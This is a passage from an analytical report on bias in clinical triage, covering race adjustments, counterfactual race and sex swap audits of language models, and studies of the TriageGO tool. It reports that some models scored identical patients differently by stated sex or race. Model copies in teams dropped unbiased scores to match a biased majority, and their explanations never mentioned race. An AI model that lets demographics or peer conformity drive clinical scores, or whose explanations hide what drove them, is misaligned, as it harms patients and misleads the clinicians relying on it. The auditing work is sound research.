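If the same information means different things in different groups, one remedy is to tell the model each patient's group. Medicine has long tried this, with mostly discouraging results. According to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) argued for reconsidering these race adjustments. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) summarizes the worry that an adjustment can put Black patients in a lower risk category and so deprive them of screening or other care. For example, a standard formula gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function than other patients with the same blood test result. According to *Algorithm Fairness in AI for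 Medicine and Healthcare* (2021), doctors therefore diagnosed fewer Black patients with chronic kidney disease and referred fewer to specialists or for transplant evaluation.

It is also unclear what race measures. A racial difference in the data may come from poverty, late screening or the exclusion of some groups from older research, and a formula that includes race can make the difference look biological. Medical societies have removed race from their formulas for kidney function, lung function, cardiovascular risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean.

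Zink and colleagues accept that some adjustments for race are harmful, but argue that removing race can also be harmful when data quality differs between groups. They studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern US and predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Family history is a known risk factor. Black participants reported a family history less often than White participants (5.9% against 8.4%) and more often didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%), although slightly more of them developed the cancer.

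A reported family history was associated with 74% higher odds of cancer among White participants but made no measurable difference among Black participants. A model that left out race used one value for everyone (26% higher odds), which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. It also treated a blank family history as equally strong evidence of lower risk in both groups, and it underestimated Black participants' risk overall. Adding race corrected this underestimate and raised the share of Black participants in the riskier half of the sample from 66.1% to 74.4%. The AUC barely changed, from 0.606 to 0.613.

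The study shows that removing race can hurt the group it is meant to protect, but poor records of family history probably explain only part of the result. Among people with no reported family history, Black participants had 38% higher odds of cancer than White participants. If one in ten of those Black participants really had a family history, and it raised their odds by 80%, roughly as it did for White participants, the group's average odds would rise by only about 8%. Zink and colleagues say that unequal screening, access to care and environment probably contributed to the rest. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) also found that including race and ethnicity improved predictions for minority patients, in a study of 4,230 people who had already had colorectal cancer.

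Licoppe and colleagues got the opposite result in emergency care. Without race, their model flagged 53.5% of the Black patients and 48.9% of the Hispanic patients whom the hospital later admitted. Adding race lowered those figures to 43.2% and 38.9%, while the figure for White patients rose slightly, from 64.7% to 65.4%. The overall AUC barely changed (0.838 without race, 0.839 with it).

These results are compatible because adding race tends to move each group's predictions towards the outcome rate recorded for that group. Black participants in the cancer study had a higher recorded rate than White participants, so their predicted risk rose. The Boston hospital had admitted 28.6% of Black patients and 43.4% of White patients, so Black patients' predicted risk fell. Whether these changes correct the predictions or add bias depends on how far the recorded rates reflect illness. A cancer registry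 is imperfect, but it depends much less on a clinician's discretion than an admission does. Zink and colleagues warn that adjusting for race may not help when the recorded outcome is biased.

A model given patients' race and trained on arterial blood samples could learn that an oximeter reading of 93% is less reassuring in a Black patient. If it were trained on treatment decisions from the veterans' hospitals instead, it could predict that a Black patient with that reading needs less care.

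Even with a good label, race is a crude substitute for the information the model needs. Skin tone varies widely among Black patients, and the error differs from one oximeter to another, so subtracting a fixed amount from every Black patient's reading would overcorrect some and undercorrect others. A more accurate oximeter would be better. Similarly, a model could learn to give less weight to an empty problem list if its inputs showed that the patient had never visited the hospital before, whatever the patient's race. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) presents a systematic way to look for variables that could replace race. The method identifies individual factors that explain a difference between groups, builds models that use those factors without the demographic variable, and compares them with the adjusted formula. The paper applies the method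 to lung function but suggests that it would work for other formulas.

Such substitutes are the best option where hospitals can collect them. Where they can't, a developer can reasonably try including race if the label is trustworthy and the change reduces the number of urgent patients the model misses in the group with poorer data. Admission is not a trustworthy label, and in Boston, including race did not reduce the number of urgent patients missed in that group. Licoppe and colleagues suggest that race may be more useful for auditing a model than as an input, which requires hospitals to keep recording it even if their triage software never uses it.

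## Swapping race and sex in tests of language models

KATE has a fixed list of inputs, and race isn't on it. A language model accepts any text that a nurse or a hospital's software sends it, and that text usually states the patient's sex and sometimes their race. To find out whether these details affect the score, researchers can run a counterfactual test, in which they change only the stated race or sex and compare the scores. Four audits published in 2025 and 2026 ran such tests for emergency triage and found that the change can affect the score, but not always in the direction that studies of nurses would suggest.

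### One record in three versions

An example from EQUITRIAGE, the audit by Young and Matthews, describes "Keisha", a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain and rapid breathing. Her pulse is 78, she is taking 46 breaths a minute, her oxygen saturation is 97%, and she rates her pain at 8 out of 10. (The record also gives a blood pressure of 211/10, which is probably a typing error.) A second version changes the patient to "DeShawn", a 59-year-old man, and nothing else. A third, blinded version deletes the line with the name, age and sex.

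The complaint and measurements come from a real visit. The hospital's data contained no names, so the researchers added a name that people would associate with the patient's sex and recorded race.

The model scores each version separately. If it puts DeShawn at level 2 and Keisha at level 3, the illness can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both records. But language models sometimes give different answers to identical text, so one pair proves little. Auditors need many pairs to see how often the score changes and whether the changes favour one version.

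### Changing the patient's sex

Young and Matthews made 9,346 pairs from visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019, leaving out pregnancy and other sex-specific complaints. The table shows how often each model scored the two versions differently. The middle columns, calculated from the paper's ratios, split the pairs scored differently by which version was rated less urgent. The last column shows how often the scores still differed after blinding.

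| Model | Scores differed | Female version less urgent | Male version less urgent | Scores differed after blinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

All five models exceeded the 5% the researchers allowed for random variation, but the last column suggests that this allowance was too small. Without the name, age and sex, the two records in a pair should be identical, so any difference between their scores is random. DeepSeek's and Mistral's scores differed about as often for identical records as for male and female ones, and Nemotron's differed more often for identical records, so the overall rate of change is poor evidence that these three models are sensitive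 to sex. Gemini was much more consistent, with only two scores changing when Young and Matthews sent it about 500 records twice.

Random changes should go in both directions equally often, so an imbalance between the middle columns is better evidence of bias. DeepSeek's imbalance was 4.4 percentage points against the female version, and Gemini's was 1.7. (The Bordeaux model trained on nurses' decisions had an imbalance of 1.1 points in the same direction.) Nemotron's was 1.8 points against the male version. The imbalances for Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano were small enough to be due to chance.

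The bias was strongest for chest pain. DeepSeek gave the female version the less urgent score in 91 chest pain pairs and the male version in 10, and the same ratio for Gemini was nearly five to one. Gemini's bias also increased with age. It slightly favoured women among patients under 45, but among those over 65 it gave the female version the less urgent score about twice as often as the male version. Young and Matthews point out that this age trend is the reverse of a known pattern in heart attack deaths, where younger women fare worst compared with men of the same age.

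The main swap changes both the name and the stated sex. To separate their effects, the researchers also changed only the stated sex, which produced a man named Keisha, or only the name, for example from Keisha to Aaliyah. When they changed only the sex, DeepSeek gave the female version the less urgent score 1.57 times as often as the male version. Changing both raised the ratio to 2.15, while changing only the name produced no imbalance. The stated sex therefore seems to cause much of DeepSeek's bias, and a matching name seems to strengthen it. But the researchers never replaced a woman's name with a man's while keeping the stated sex, so they didn't test the effect of a gendered name alone.

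With Gemini, neither change alone put women at a disadvantage, and Young and Matthews conclude that its bias arises from the combination. This conclusion is less certain, because they ran Gemini's partial swaps through a different online service from the one that scored the original records. The switch may have caused many of the changes in scores, since about 18% of scores changed even when one woman's name replaced another's.

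### Changing race

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) varied race and sex together in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*. Testing them separately can hide a bias. If a model rated Black men as more urgent than White men, and Black women as less urgent than White women by the same amount, its average scores for Black and White patients would be equal.

In the journal version, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (2026), the researchers started with 205 patients from the public part of the Boston data and wrote 12 versions of each record, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. After they dropped records with mostly missing data, 2,280 versions remained, equivalent to 190 patients. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B.

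Differences by sex were larger in some racial groups than in others. No model gave White men the most urgent average score. GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two of the groups were 2.38 and 3.05, a gap of two-thirds of a level between patients with identical symptoms. o3-mini showed no significant bias, though a small bias could easily go undetected in a sample of 190 patients.

A more recent audit, Wang, Wang and Yang's *Disparity Laundering* (2026), found a small but consistent effect of race. The researchers inserted one word into 120 Boston records, so that "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male". They tested five open models, first alone and then in teams. Each team was five copies of one model, which scored the patient separately and then revised their scores over two rounds after receiving some of the other copies' answers. A final step combined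 the results. The researchers varied which copies received which answers, using four arrangements, for a total of 20 combinations of model and arrangement.

| Model | Scores the swap changed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Team gap, in ESI levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 0.03–0.06 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 0.02–0.07 |
| MedGemma 27B | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 0.04–0.06 |
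| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 0.03–0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 0.04–0.06 |

The first three columns of figures are for the models working alone, and the last shows the range across the four team arrangements. In all 20 combinations, the Black version had the more urgent average score. A gap of 0.05 equals moving five in every 100 patients up one level. All the combinations used the same 120 records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 20 separate studies would be. But the direction was the same in five models from different developers, and the Hispanic and Asian versions also usually got more urgent scores than the White one.

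The teams didn't correct the bias, because the copies shared it. In one case, three of the five copies rated the Black version as more urgent. The other two scored the Black and White versions equally, as an unbiased model would, but then changed their answers to match the majority.

Accuracy was almost the same for both versions. Each model's average error, measured against the levels the hospital had recorded for 60 of the patients, differed between them by no more than 0.034 of a level. This is weak evidence that the swaps had little effect on scores. A swap that moves one score in ten by one level can change the average error by at most 0.1 of a level, and the models' errors averaged 0.7 to 1.0 levels. Some of the score changes also reduced the error, because the models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had.

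Reading the models' explanations wouldn't have revealed the bias either. Wang and colleagues collected 1,983 explanations from cases where a team's decision differed between the two versions, and none mentioned race.

### Income, housing and language

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of details on children's records. The researchers used 352 real visits and 245 practice cases in the style of the ESI handbook. The original records stated no race or social circumstances, and the researchers added one detail at a time. They tested Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and a 7B version they had trained further on triage cases), four versions of MedGemma, MedLLaMA2-7B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They dropped one small MedGemma model because it gave such inconsistent answers to identical records.

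Adding a race or language changed 53% of GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the real visits, but only 5% of the specially trained Qwen model's. These figures compare records with and without the added detail, so they measure sensitivity to any added text as well as bias. Adding a race affected the original Qwen2.5-7B much more than which race it was. Describing the child as White changed 15.9% of its scores, and describing the child as Black changed 19.0%. In both cases, changes towards less urgent scores outnumbered changes towards more urgent ones by about two percentage points.

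Living conditions and language had clearer effects. The table shows how six details changed the same model's scores.

| Added detail | Became less urgent | Became more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |

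The prompt included an instruction to ignore all of these details. As in the 32-variable study by Zhang, signs of disadvantage tended to make the scores more urgent.

Aljohani and colleagues also checked that the specially trained model could respond to details they added. When they wrote that the child was having a seizure, it gave every patient a more urgent score. This check matters because a model that put everyone at level 3 would pass any swap test. But the model had learned from nurses' scores, and swapping race or housing would not reveal whether it had also learned to underrate certain symptoms.

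The model's scores also changed with working conditions. When the added text said that the patient had arrived during a busy night or weekend, 10.5% of scores became less urgent and 2.8% became more urgent.

### Removing race and sex from the prompt

If a stated detail biases the score, the simplest remedy is to delete it. This blinding reduced Gemini's score changes to almost nothing and barely lowered its agreement with the hospital's nurses (weighted kappa fell from 0.598 to 0.584). DeepSeek's imbalance between the sexes necessarily disappeared because the records were now identical, but its agreement with the nurses fell from 0.535 to 0.446. Some of that loss probably came from removing age, which a triage nurse needs to know.

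Young and Matthews therefore tried removing only the name and sex. DeepSeek's ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.25 instead of 1.00. They attribute the remaining imbalance to age, which is hard to accept because both patients in a pair are the same age. They compared each blinded record with its original, which still stated the patient's sex, so the imbalance may come from bias in the original scores.

Software also has to remove race and sex early enough. When Wang and colleagues removed race only from the final step, the gap between Black and White patients changed by no more than about 0.02 of a level. The five copies had already received the patient's race, and its effect reached the final step through their scores. Giving every copy a record without race or sex eliminated the gap, with little change in accuracy.

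The researchers also tried giving each copy a different version of the patient (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or unstated) and giving the final step a neutral record. This guarantees one decision per patient, whatever the patient's race. In teams where every copy could read all the others' answers, it cut the gap between the copies given the Black and White versions by 67% to 94%. But the method seems unnecessarily complicated where software can delete race from the record.

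Telling a model to be fair was much less reliable. An instruction to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but left DeepSeek's almost unchanged, at 2.12. The instruction roughly tripled the share of Mistral's scores that changed and nearly quadrupled the share for GPT-4.1-Nano. In the study of teams, warning each copy about stereotypes widened the racial gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Mentioning race or sex in a prompt may make a model more sensitive to it, though neither study tested that explanation.

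Asking models to reason step by step didn't help either. In EQUITRIAGE it lowered all five models' agreement with nurses, and Gemini put 93% of patients at level 1. A result that extreme may reflect a problem with the prompt or with how the researchers extracted the answers, so it is weak evidence against reasoning in general.

### Comparing the direction with nurses' decisions

Most studies of US nurses have found that they give Black patients less urgent scores, and Zhang cites a finding that Black men were 41% more likely than White women to be undertriaged. The five models in the study of teams gave Black patients more urgent scores. The largest gap was about the size of the one Joseph and colleagues found in the opposite direction among nurses for chest pain (0.07 of a level). DeepSeek and Gemini were biased against women with chest pain, as clinicians were in some studies, while Nemotron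 slightly favoured women overall.

None of the audits established why the racial effect is reversed. Language models learn from text that includes many reports that Black patients get too little care, and developers also train the models to avoid discrimination. Either could make a model more cautious when a record lists the patient as Black.

A shift in favour of a disadvantaged group still fails the counterfactual test, because the test requires the same score for the same illness. In practice, if a department has one free bed and two patients with the same symptoms, giving one a more urgent score makes the other wait longer. Wang and colleagues add that overtriage can expose patients to unnecessary tests and admissions.

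The shift would be a poor way to make up for nurses' bias. A nurse who doubts a patient's chest pain may record it as mild discomfort. A small push towards urgency for every Black patient might not be enough to help that person, and it would also raise the scores of patients whom the nurse had assessed correctly. The averages for Black and White patients could become equal while the same people remained undertriaged.

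A model that fails the test is not necessarily biased, however. One that had learned to correct for pulse oximeter error in Black patients would fail a race swap. To defend a racial difference in scores on these grounds, a developer would have to show that the difference appears where there is a medical reason for it and that it helps the model identify urgent patients. The audits contain no such evidence.

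### How a biased model can be well calibrated

DeepSeek had the largest imbalance between the sexes in EQUITRIAGE and one of the two smallest calibration gaps (1.3 percentage points). An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model scores male and female versions of the same 1,000 patients. It puts 500 of the male versions at level 2, where 290 of the patients (58%) were admitted, and 500 at level 3, where 215 (43%) were. These rates are close to DeepSeek's. It scores the female versions the same way, except that it puts 44 of them at level 3 instead of level 2, to match DeepSeek's imbalance of 4.4 points. If half of those 44 patients were admitted, the admission rate for female versions is 268 of 456 (59%) at level 2 and 237 of 544 (44%) at level 3. Both are within one percentage point of the male rates.

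The calibration gap is tiny because the patients who moved were borderline and few compared with the number at each level. But a hospital that audited only calibration would miss that 44 women in every 1,000 would have a less urgent score than a man with the same record.

### What a swap can't test

KATE receives the patient's sex but not their race, so only a sex swap would show anything new about it.

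Changing only the word for a patient's race or sex also leaves every proxy for it in the record. If a record mentions sickle cell disease, changing "Black" to "White" describes an unusual White patient and doesn't test how the model responds to the disease. The swap doesn't change what the nurse chose to ask or write down, either. Lee and colleagues found that models agreed with nurses more closely when the prompt included similar past patients and their scores. Those examples could bring the nurses' biases into the prompt, and swapping the new patient's race wouldn't reveal them.

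Sex can also be medically relevant. Abdominal pain in a young woman may be a sign of an ectopic pregnancy, so a more urgent score for the female version could be correct. Excluding records that mention pregnancy doesn't solve this, because the danger is often a pregnancy that nobody has recognized. Lee and colleagues accept that sex may justify different decisions, but they treat every difference as bias because the ESI guidelines contain no explicit rules based on demographics.

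Three of the four audits used records from the same Boston hospital, and all four tested short written cases, which leave out a patient's appearance and voice. Most of the models they tested date from 2024 or 2025, and none were among the leading models of late 2026. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4, on 50 written cases in October, but it was designed to measure accuracy, response quality, safety and repeatability, not the effect of race or sex. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* varied race and sex in tests of a consumer product, but the product was meant to tell people how soon to seek care, not to rank patients who had already arrived.

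These results can't show whether newer models are less biased. In EQUITRIAGE, DeepSeek favoured men and Nemotron slightly favoured women on the same records with the same prompt, so one model's result doesn't reliably predict another's.

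## TriageGO in three emergency departments

Hospitals have used TriageGO for years, and researchers have compared nurses' decisions before and after they had it, including by patients' race, ethnicity and language. These comparisons are the closest thing so far to a field test of whether a triage model reduces bias. The audits of language models did not include nurses who could accept or reject the scores.

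### From three risks to one level

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore developed TriageGO. According to Hinson (2023), one of the developers, the university's hospital introduced it in 2017 to replace the ESI. It has since become a commercial product.

TriageGO predicts three outcomes from the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, complaint, five vital signs and active medical problems. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) defines these outcomes as critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery (within 12 hours of the decision about where the patient goes next) and hospital admission.

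In the version Teeple and colleagues studied, a separate random forest predicts each outcome. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of past visits. A risk of 15% or more for either critical care or an emergency procedure leads to level 1, and Teeple and colleagues used 10% as the boundary between levels 2 and 3. A patient with a 12% risk of critical care would get level 2. If neither risk is high enough for level 1 or 2, the predicted chance of admission determines whether the patient gets level 3, 4 or 5. The developers train the models separately for each hospital, and the cut-offs can differ too.

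Clinicians have much more discretion over admission, which the lower triage levels depend on, than over the outcomes that set the boundary between levels 2 and 3.

The rule also defines urgency more narrowly than the ESI, which takes severe pain into account. TriageGO has no input for a pain rating, and severe pain affects its top two levels only if it helps to predict critical care or surgery. A patient in a sickle cell crisis who is likely to be admitted but unlikely to need intensive care could get level 3 from the tool and level 2 from a nurse following the ESI handbook. Because most US patients with sickle cell disease are Black, this could create a racial disparity even if the model predicted all three outcomes perfectly.

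The nurse makes the final decision and can correct such a recommendation, which appears within seconds with the main reasons for it. But according to Brooks, in *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, most hospitals using the tool let nurses move only one level up or down from its recommendation. That would be enough for the patient in a sickle cell crisis, but not for a patient whom the tool puts at level 4 and the nurse would put at level 2 after hearing that a headache came on suddenly.

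### Why race is not an input

The developers left out race and ethnicity because they didn't want the model to learn biased patterns from past decisions and apply them to new patients. "The algorithms have no conscience," Hinson told Brooks. But he said that leaving out these variables may not remove all bias, for example if one group's problem lists are less complete. The team therefore checks at each new hospital whether predictions are equally accurate across groups, and he said that at Johns Hopkins they were.

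That is a better argument than blindness alone, and Teeple and colleagues' results for a model patterned on TriageGO partly support it. The following results use the information available at triage. A patient counts as missed if the predicted risk of the outcome was below 10%.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, critical care or death | 0.852 | 0.838 |
| Patients with that outcome missed | 66.9% | 70.1% |
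| AUC, emergency procedure | 0.739 | 0.627 |
| Patients with that outcome missed | 87.6% | 95.8% |

The model's results for Black and White patients were close for critical care. For emergency procedures, it ranked White patients much less accurately, but these estimates are less precise because only about 1% of visits led to a procedure. Its predicted admission risks were also further from the observed rates for White patients (by an average of 7.1 percentage points, against 1.9 for Black patients). "Equally accurate" is therefore fair for critical care but too strong for the other two outcomes. The model did better for Black patients on most of these measures, but with a 20% cut-off for admission, it missed 41.7% of the Black patients who were admitted, compared with 38.5% of the White patients. These comparisons assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, which is least safe for admission.

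The model's 10% cut-off for critical care flagged only 4% to 5% of visits, while nurses usually give level 1 or 2 to far more patients, so the high miss rates don't mean that the model is worse than a nurse. A lower cut-off would catch more of the critically ill but cause more false alarms.

### What changed when nurses had the tool

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) covers 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven health system. The departments started using TriageGO at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, and the study compares the 180 days before each department's start with the 180 days after. The shares of visits at each triage level given below come from the visit counts that Levin and colleagues report for the same study.

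| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Critical-care patients identified at triage | 78.8% | 83.1% |

The share of critical-care patients whom nurses missed fell by about a fifth, from 21.2% to 16.9%. The share of patients rated level 1 or 2 also fell, so the improvement did not come from rating more people as urgent. If the patients were similar in both periods, nurses became better at identifying who was critically ill.

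Taylor and colleagues observed no change in how well nurses identified patients who needed emergency surgery. This fits the Johns Hopkins results, where the model was weakest at predicting emergency procedures. If the tool seldom flags these patients, it can't do much to help nurses who miss them.

The largest change was the shift from level 3 to levels 4 and 5. This can help everyone if it takes patients with minor problems out of the main queue, and the median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292. But the tool relies on predicted admissions to assign these levels, so bias in past admissions could put too many of one group's patients at level 4, and better identification of critical-care patients would not reveal that. The share of visits at level 3 fell by 18.7% in relative terms. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health* (2025),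 a notice for a webinar with the researchers, calls this a "safe reclassification of 18.7% of mid-acuity patients", but no patients were reclassified, because the visits before and after were different ones.

Results also differed between nurses who often agreed with the tool and those who seldom did. The nurses themselves decided how often to agree, so this comparison is not a test of the advice. Skilled nurses may often agree with the tool because they have already reached the same conclusion, in which case they would have done just as well without it. Nurses on different shifts also see different patients, and agreement is easier when the cases are clear. To measure the effect of following the advice, researchers would have to vary the advice itself, for instance by showing it on some randomly chosen visits and hiding it on others.

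### Why the tool may not explain the change

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. Suppose a similar hospital without TriageGO had gone from identifying 79% of its critical-care patients to 82% over the same months, perhaps because it had filled nursing vacancies. Only about one point of the 4.3-point gain at Yale could then be credited to the tool. Without such a hospital for comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain came from TriageGO.

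Seasonal differences may have affected the before-and-after comparisons. If the 180-day periods fell immediately before and after each department's start date, the first department's "before" period ran from late November 2020 to mid-May 2021, and its "after" period from then until mid-November. The last department's periods ran from October 2022 to early April 2023 and from then until the end of September. Both departments' comparisons would then be between a colder half-year and a warmer one, and the first includes a pandemic winter. Winter brings more patients with serious chest infections, who may be easier or harder to identify than other critically ill patients.

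Visits also rose by 9.6%. Levin and colleagues credit this to the capacity that shorter stays created, but some patients may have been returning to hospitals they had avoided during the pandemic. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers attributed 16 of the 19 minutes saved per visit to the tool. They could adjust only for recorded factors, and they acknowledge that others may have contributed.

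The staggered start offered a partial remedy. The last department worked without TriageGO for nearly two years after the first had adopted it, so researchers could have used it as a control, subtracting any change there from the change at the first department. This would have removed the effects of seasons and of the pandemic where they were the same at both sites. It would not have removed the effects of a new manager or a training course at one of them. (Kaiser Permanente's plan to introduce a different machine learning tool in 21 departments, which AHRQ's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department* describes, offers another chance to do this.)

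### The equity analysis

The three-page paper *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) examined the results by race, ethnicity and language. The webinar notice summarizes the finding as more accurate detection of severe illness, "especially for marginalized groups", but gives no figures for any group. AI CERTs' *Racial Disparity Report spotlights AI triage inequities* reports that sensitivity, the share of high-severity patients identified, rose by 7.7 percentage points for Black patients and 2.4 for White patients. These figures are unconfirmed and lack confidence intervals, so they are not reliable evidence.

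There are two good reasons to expect a result in this direction. If nurses miss more emergencies in one group, a tool that catches the same proportion of missed emergencies in every group will help that group most. A language barrier also makes it harder for a nurse to take a history, but TriageGO uses information such as vital signs and means of arrival, which don't depend on conversation. Its advice may therefore be most useful when the nurse and patient can't talk easily.

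However, showing that the gap narrowed requires confidence intervals for each group's gain. Ashour and colleagues assumed in their projections that 2.5% of visits involve critical illness. At that rate, the three departments would have had about 2,100 critical-care patients in the "before" period, and the overall gain of 4.3 points would have a margin of error of about 2.3 points. A group that made up a tenth of visits would have had only about 210 such patients. If nurses identified 75% of them before and 80% afterwards, the margin of error on that five-point gain would be about eight points, and the difference between two groups' gains would be even more uncertain.

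A group that did badly by chance in the first period will also tend to improve in the second, whatever the hospital does. This regression to the mean matters most when groups are small and when researchers single out the group with the lowest starting figure.

Overtriage by group also matters, because a rise in sensitivity could mean either that nurses became better at recognizing illness in Black patients or that they gave more of them urgent scores, whether or not they were sick. Fewer patients overall got level 1 or 2 after the change, so a general rise in urgent scores is unlikely, but the share could still have risen in one group and fallen in another.

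Ashour and colleagues rated the equity study at serious risk of bias, meaning that its design could give a misleading answer, not that the tool treats groups unfairly. They gave this rating mainly because the study had no control group and other things could have changed over time. The same objection applies to the overall results, but it weakens the equity claim more, because any change in staffing, interpreters or training that helped one group more than another would look like an effect of the tool.

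The researchers also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Hinson, Levin and Benjamin Steinhart listed affiliations with Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, a Danaher company, on the equity paper, and Levin and Steinhart led its data analysis. Johns Hopkins has licensed the technology to Radiometer, another Danaher company, and is entitled to royalties, as are Levin and Hinson. Andrew Taylor, who led the study of the three departments, has reported research funding from Beckman Coulter. Developers are often the first to study their own tools, but they also chose which outcomes and groups to emphasize here, so an independent team should repeat the analysis.

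### Three comparisons that can disagree

The evidence on TriageGO addresses three questions. The first is whether the model alone outperforms a nurse. Levin, Toerper and colleagues (2018) compared an early version with the ESI and concluded that it better distinguished patients by their later outcomes, though Ashour and colleagues rated that study at high risk of bias. The comparison also favours the model, because its developers trained it to predict those outcomes, while a nurse using the ESI must also consider pain and distress.

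Taylor and colleagues studied whether nurses do better with the model than without it, which matters more to patients. Hinson and colleagues studied whether the gap between groups shrinks when nurses have the model. A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to another.

Suppose 100 critically ill patients arrive from each of two groups, and nurses accept some of the tool's advice to raise a score but ignore all its advice to lower one.

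| Critically ill patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Identified by nurses alone | 80 | 70 |
| Identified by the tool alone | 75 | 75 |
| Missed by nurses but flagged by the tool | 12 | 18 |
| Of those, raised by nurses on the tool's advice | 9 | 6 |
| Identified by nurses with the tool | 89 | 76 |

The tool alone identifies the same number of patients in both groups, and nurses identify more patients in each group with the tool than without it. But the gap between the groups grows from 10 patients to 13 when nurses use the tool, because they accept three-quarters of its corrections for group A and only a third for group B. If they had accepted two-thirds in each group, they would have identified 88 and 82 patients, and the gap would have shrunk to 6. The tool is the same in both cases, so a hospital could not predict which result to expect even from a perfect audit of the tool's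 recommendations.

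## The evidence needed to claim that a model is less biased

Hospitals and developers make similar-sounding claims about bias in triage models, but these claims require different evidence. For example, KATE's developers claimed that the model mitigates racial bias when they had shown only that it does not use race.

| Claim | Evidence required | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not use race | A full list of inputs, including any free text and older records | Other inputs may be proxies, or less accurate for one group |
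| It treats like patients alike | A counterfactual test and a test for proxies | The record may describe similar patients differently |
| It errs equally | Undertriage and overtriage rates by group, with intervals | The reference standard may be biased |
| It is less biased than nurses | Those rates for nurses and model on the same patients | Nurses may ignore its advice, or follow it selectively |
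| It reduces disparities in care | A controlled trial that measures treatment and outcomes by group | Other hospitals may get a different result |

Swapping a patient's stated race leaves every proxy for race in place, so a test for proxies has to use real records. Auditors can train a second model to predict patients' race from the triage model's inputs, as Adam and colleagues did with nursing notes. If the second model succeeds, they can check whether the triage model scores patients of different races differently when the reference standard puts them at the same level. If the scores differ, removing the suspect inputs one at a time may show which of them matter, though the difference could also come from a symptom that the triage model gives too little weight to in all patients.

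### Scoring nurses and a model on the same patients

To compare a model with nurses, researchers need both scores for every patient. The nurse has to record a score before seeing the model's recommendation, because the recommendation can influence the nurse's score. The model should receive only the information available when the nurse scored the patient, not diagnoses or test results added later. Researchers should keep patients with incomplete records and those who left before seeing a clinician in the sample, since some groups may be more common among them.

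The reference standard should be independent of both the nurse and the model. KATE's test met neither condition, because the graders had helped to correct the model's labels and worked from the nurses' notes. It would be better for a second clinician to interview a random sample of patients soon after triage. A panel could then score those interviews without knowing what the nurse or the model had decided. Researchers could check the panel's scores against time-critical treatments and deaths, including deaths after discharge. Panel scores and patient outcomes have different faults as standards, so a gap that appears under both is harder to dismiss.

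A study that claims a model is less biased than nurses should report undertriage and overtriage for both, in each patient group, with confidence intervals. It should also report calibration by group, which can be measured for nurses as well as models. For example, among the patients a nurse puts at level 3, the share who turn out to need critical treatment should be about the same in each group.

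These measures will usually conflict if the groups have different rates of urgent illness, so the researchers have to choose the main one before they see the results. A reasonable choice is the change in the undertriage gap:

change in gap = (nurses' rate in group B − nurses' rate in group A) − (model's rate in group B − model's rate in group A).

If nurses undertriage 30% of urgent patients in group B and 20% in group A, and the model undertriages 22% and 18%, the gap shrinks by 6 percentage points, from 10 to 4. A model could also close the gap by undertriaging more patients in both groups. If it undertriaged 35% of urgent patients in each group, the gap would fall to zero, but urgent patients in both groups would be in more danger than with nurses. The study plan should therefore also require that undertriage does not rise in any group, and set a limit on overtriage.

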